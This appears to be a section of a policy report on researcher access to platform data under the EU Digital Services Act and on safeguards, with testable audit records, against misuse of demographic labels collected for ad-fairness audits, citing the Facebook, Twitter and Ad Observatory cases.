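*Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers who are refused broad access on privacy grounds may not know enough about a platform's data to write a narrower request. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these superficial. The Commission's detailed rules do not require the catalogues to be exhaustive, though researchers may request data that a catalogue omits.

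To audit job ads by sex, a researcher could ask only for the number of eligible and delivered impressions among men and women for each Dutch ad, with small numbers removed. This requires no names or individual records, and discrimination is one of the risks that the Digital Services Act allows researchers to study. An audit by ethnic origin would be harder, because condition (d) of the AI Act's Article 4a might stop the platform from sharing any labels it created.

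Researchers also have trouble getting public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained refusals and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms reject projects that they believe do not contribute exclusively to understanding systemic risks in the EU. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data and partly for an inadequate ad repository.

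### When platforms cite privacy

In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran the Ad Observatory. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw on Facebook and the platform's explanations for showing them. This let the researchers study targeting without relying on Facebook's archive.

Facebook argued that the extension broke its rules against automated collection and gathered information about people who had not agreed to take part. It also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook already displayed on their ads. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it respected users' privacy. The FTC wrote to Facebook that the settlement did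 not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Facebook had reason to be wary. In 2014 an academic at Cambridge University used a personality quiz to collect data about volunteers and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. But anyone could inspect the Ad Observatory's code, and Facebook could have asked for specific changes to it. Closing the accounts also cut off the team's access to Facebook's Ad Library, which contained public data.

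The same argument extends to how researchers may use data once they have access. Platforms told EU lawmakers that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Weller answered that the platforms themselves regularly sell such data. This makes the platforms look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that researchers' systems are secure.

Meta lets researchers export only aggregated results from its Content Library, a collection of public posts. Democracy Reporting International (2025) considers this disproportionate for public data and would reserve such closed systems for riskier material. Group labels linked to individual ad histories are risky enough to justify one. In their 2021 audit of job ads, Imana and colleagues asked platforms to replace improvised privacy limits with differential privacy. Auditors can calculate how differential privacy affects their results. Regulators could require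 such a system, which *The Accountability Paradox* estimates a large platform could build in six to twelve months.

### Protective data that companies reused for advertising

Social media companies have targeted ads using data they collected to protect users. In 2018 Giridhari Venkatadri, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook let advertisers reach people through phone numbers that users had provided only to secure their accounts. The researchers added a number to a test account for security, uploaded it as part of an advertiser's customer list, and checked whether Facebook matched it to the account. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook banned the company from using such numbers for advertising.

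From 2013 to 2019, more than 140 million users gave Twitter phone numbers or email addresses that it said would help protect their accounts. Twitter also used this contact information to match people to advertisers' lists. In 2022 it paid $150 million to settle a US government case over the practice.

There appears to be no documented case of a platform using labels from a fairness audit to target ads, though few platforms have collected such labels. But the Facebook and Twitter cases show that data collected to protect users can still end up in an advertising system.

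Group totals can also cause harm. In 1942 the US Census Bureau helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans to internment camps by supplying counts of how many lived in small areas. The counts contained no names, so hiding individuals' identities would not have protected the group.

### Controls and the records that test them

Promises to use labels responsibly are hard to check. Each promise needs a record that could show someone had broken it.

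| Control | Misuse it prevents | Record that would show it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A written purpose | Using audit data for unrelated research or marketing | A query that answers no approved question |
| A ban on targeting and model training | Advertisers avoiding a group, or ad software learning from its members' labels | A data transfer from the label store to an advertising system |
| Separate staff | One employee matching names, race and ad histories | A permissions list with the same person on both teams |
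| Logged access | Employees looking up individuals | A gap in the log, or a search for a planted record |
| Deletion dates | Thieves, new owners or the police using old labels | A copy or backup that still opens after the date |
| Affected groups' say over categories | Categories that hide people or expose them to harm | A category in the data that the groups' representatives had rejected |
| Penalties | Companies treating misuse as a business expense | A confirmed breach that led to no sanction |

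The stated purpose of an audit has to be narrow enough to exclude some uses of the data. "Improving fairness" is too broad because it would permit almost any analysis. A purpose such as "comparing the delivery of housing ads to Black and white users from March to May, and publishing totals" would exclude a study of those users' spending.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that the EU's ban on ads based on sensitive profiles applies even when a GDPR exception lets a platform process the data. The ban does not cover sex, so an audit agreement must separately forbid reusing sex labels. The agreement should also state whether the platform may train software on group totals, as Meta did to correct its housing ads. An auditor can test compliance with the ban as Venkatadri and colleagues tested Facebook, by giving otherwise identical test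 accounts different labels in the audit file and checking whether their ads differ.

Separating staff works best when their access is also logged, because a manager may be able to change the permissions. The log should record who made each query, when, and for which approved purpose. An outside body should receive a copy of each entry immediately, so that the platform can't edit the log later without being caught. The auditor can also plant records of invented people. No legitimate analysis would look them up individually, so anyone who does should have to explain why.

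To check deletion, the auditor needs a list of every copy, including backups. After the deletion deadline, a reviewer can ask the platform to rerun the analysis, which should be impossible if every copy has been deleted. If someone has used the labels to train a model, deleting the file is not enough. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete both users' photos and the face-recognition software it had developed with them.

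Representatives of the affected groups should be able to reject a category, or a table for a small area, before anyone collects the data, because a later meeting can only record their objections. Choosing representatives is difficult. Dutch residents of Moroccan background, for instance, may disagree about whether they want a separate category, and an established organisation may not speak for the poorest among them. Publishing the reasons for each decision would at least let others in the group challenge it.

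Penalties should apply to auditors as well as platforms. The Digital Services Act lets regulators withdraw a researcher's access at any time, as *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, explains. Twitter paid $150 million, about 3% of its 2021 revenue, after six years of misuse. A company that expects to go undetected for that long may decide the risk is worth taking. Regulators should therefore punish a missing access log or deletion record as severely as the misuse it could have revealed. Otherwise, a dishonest company would do best to keep no records.
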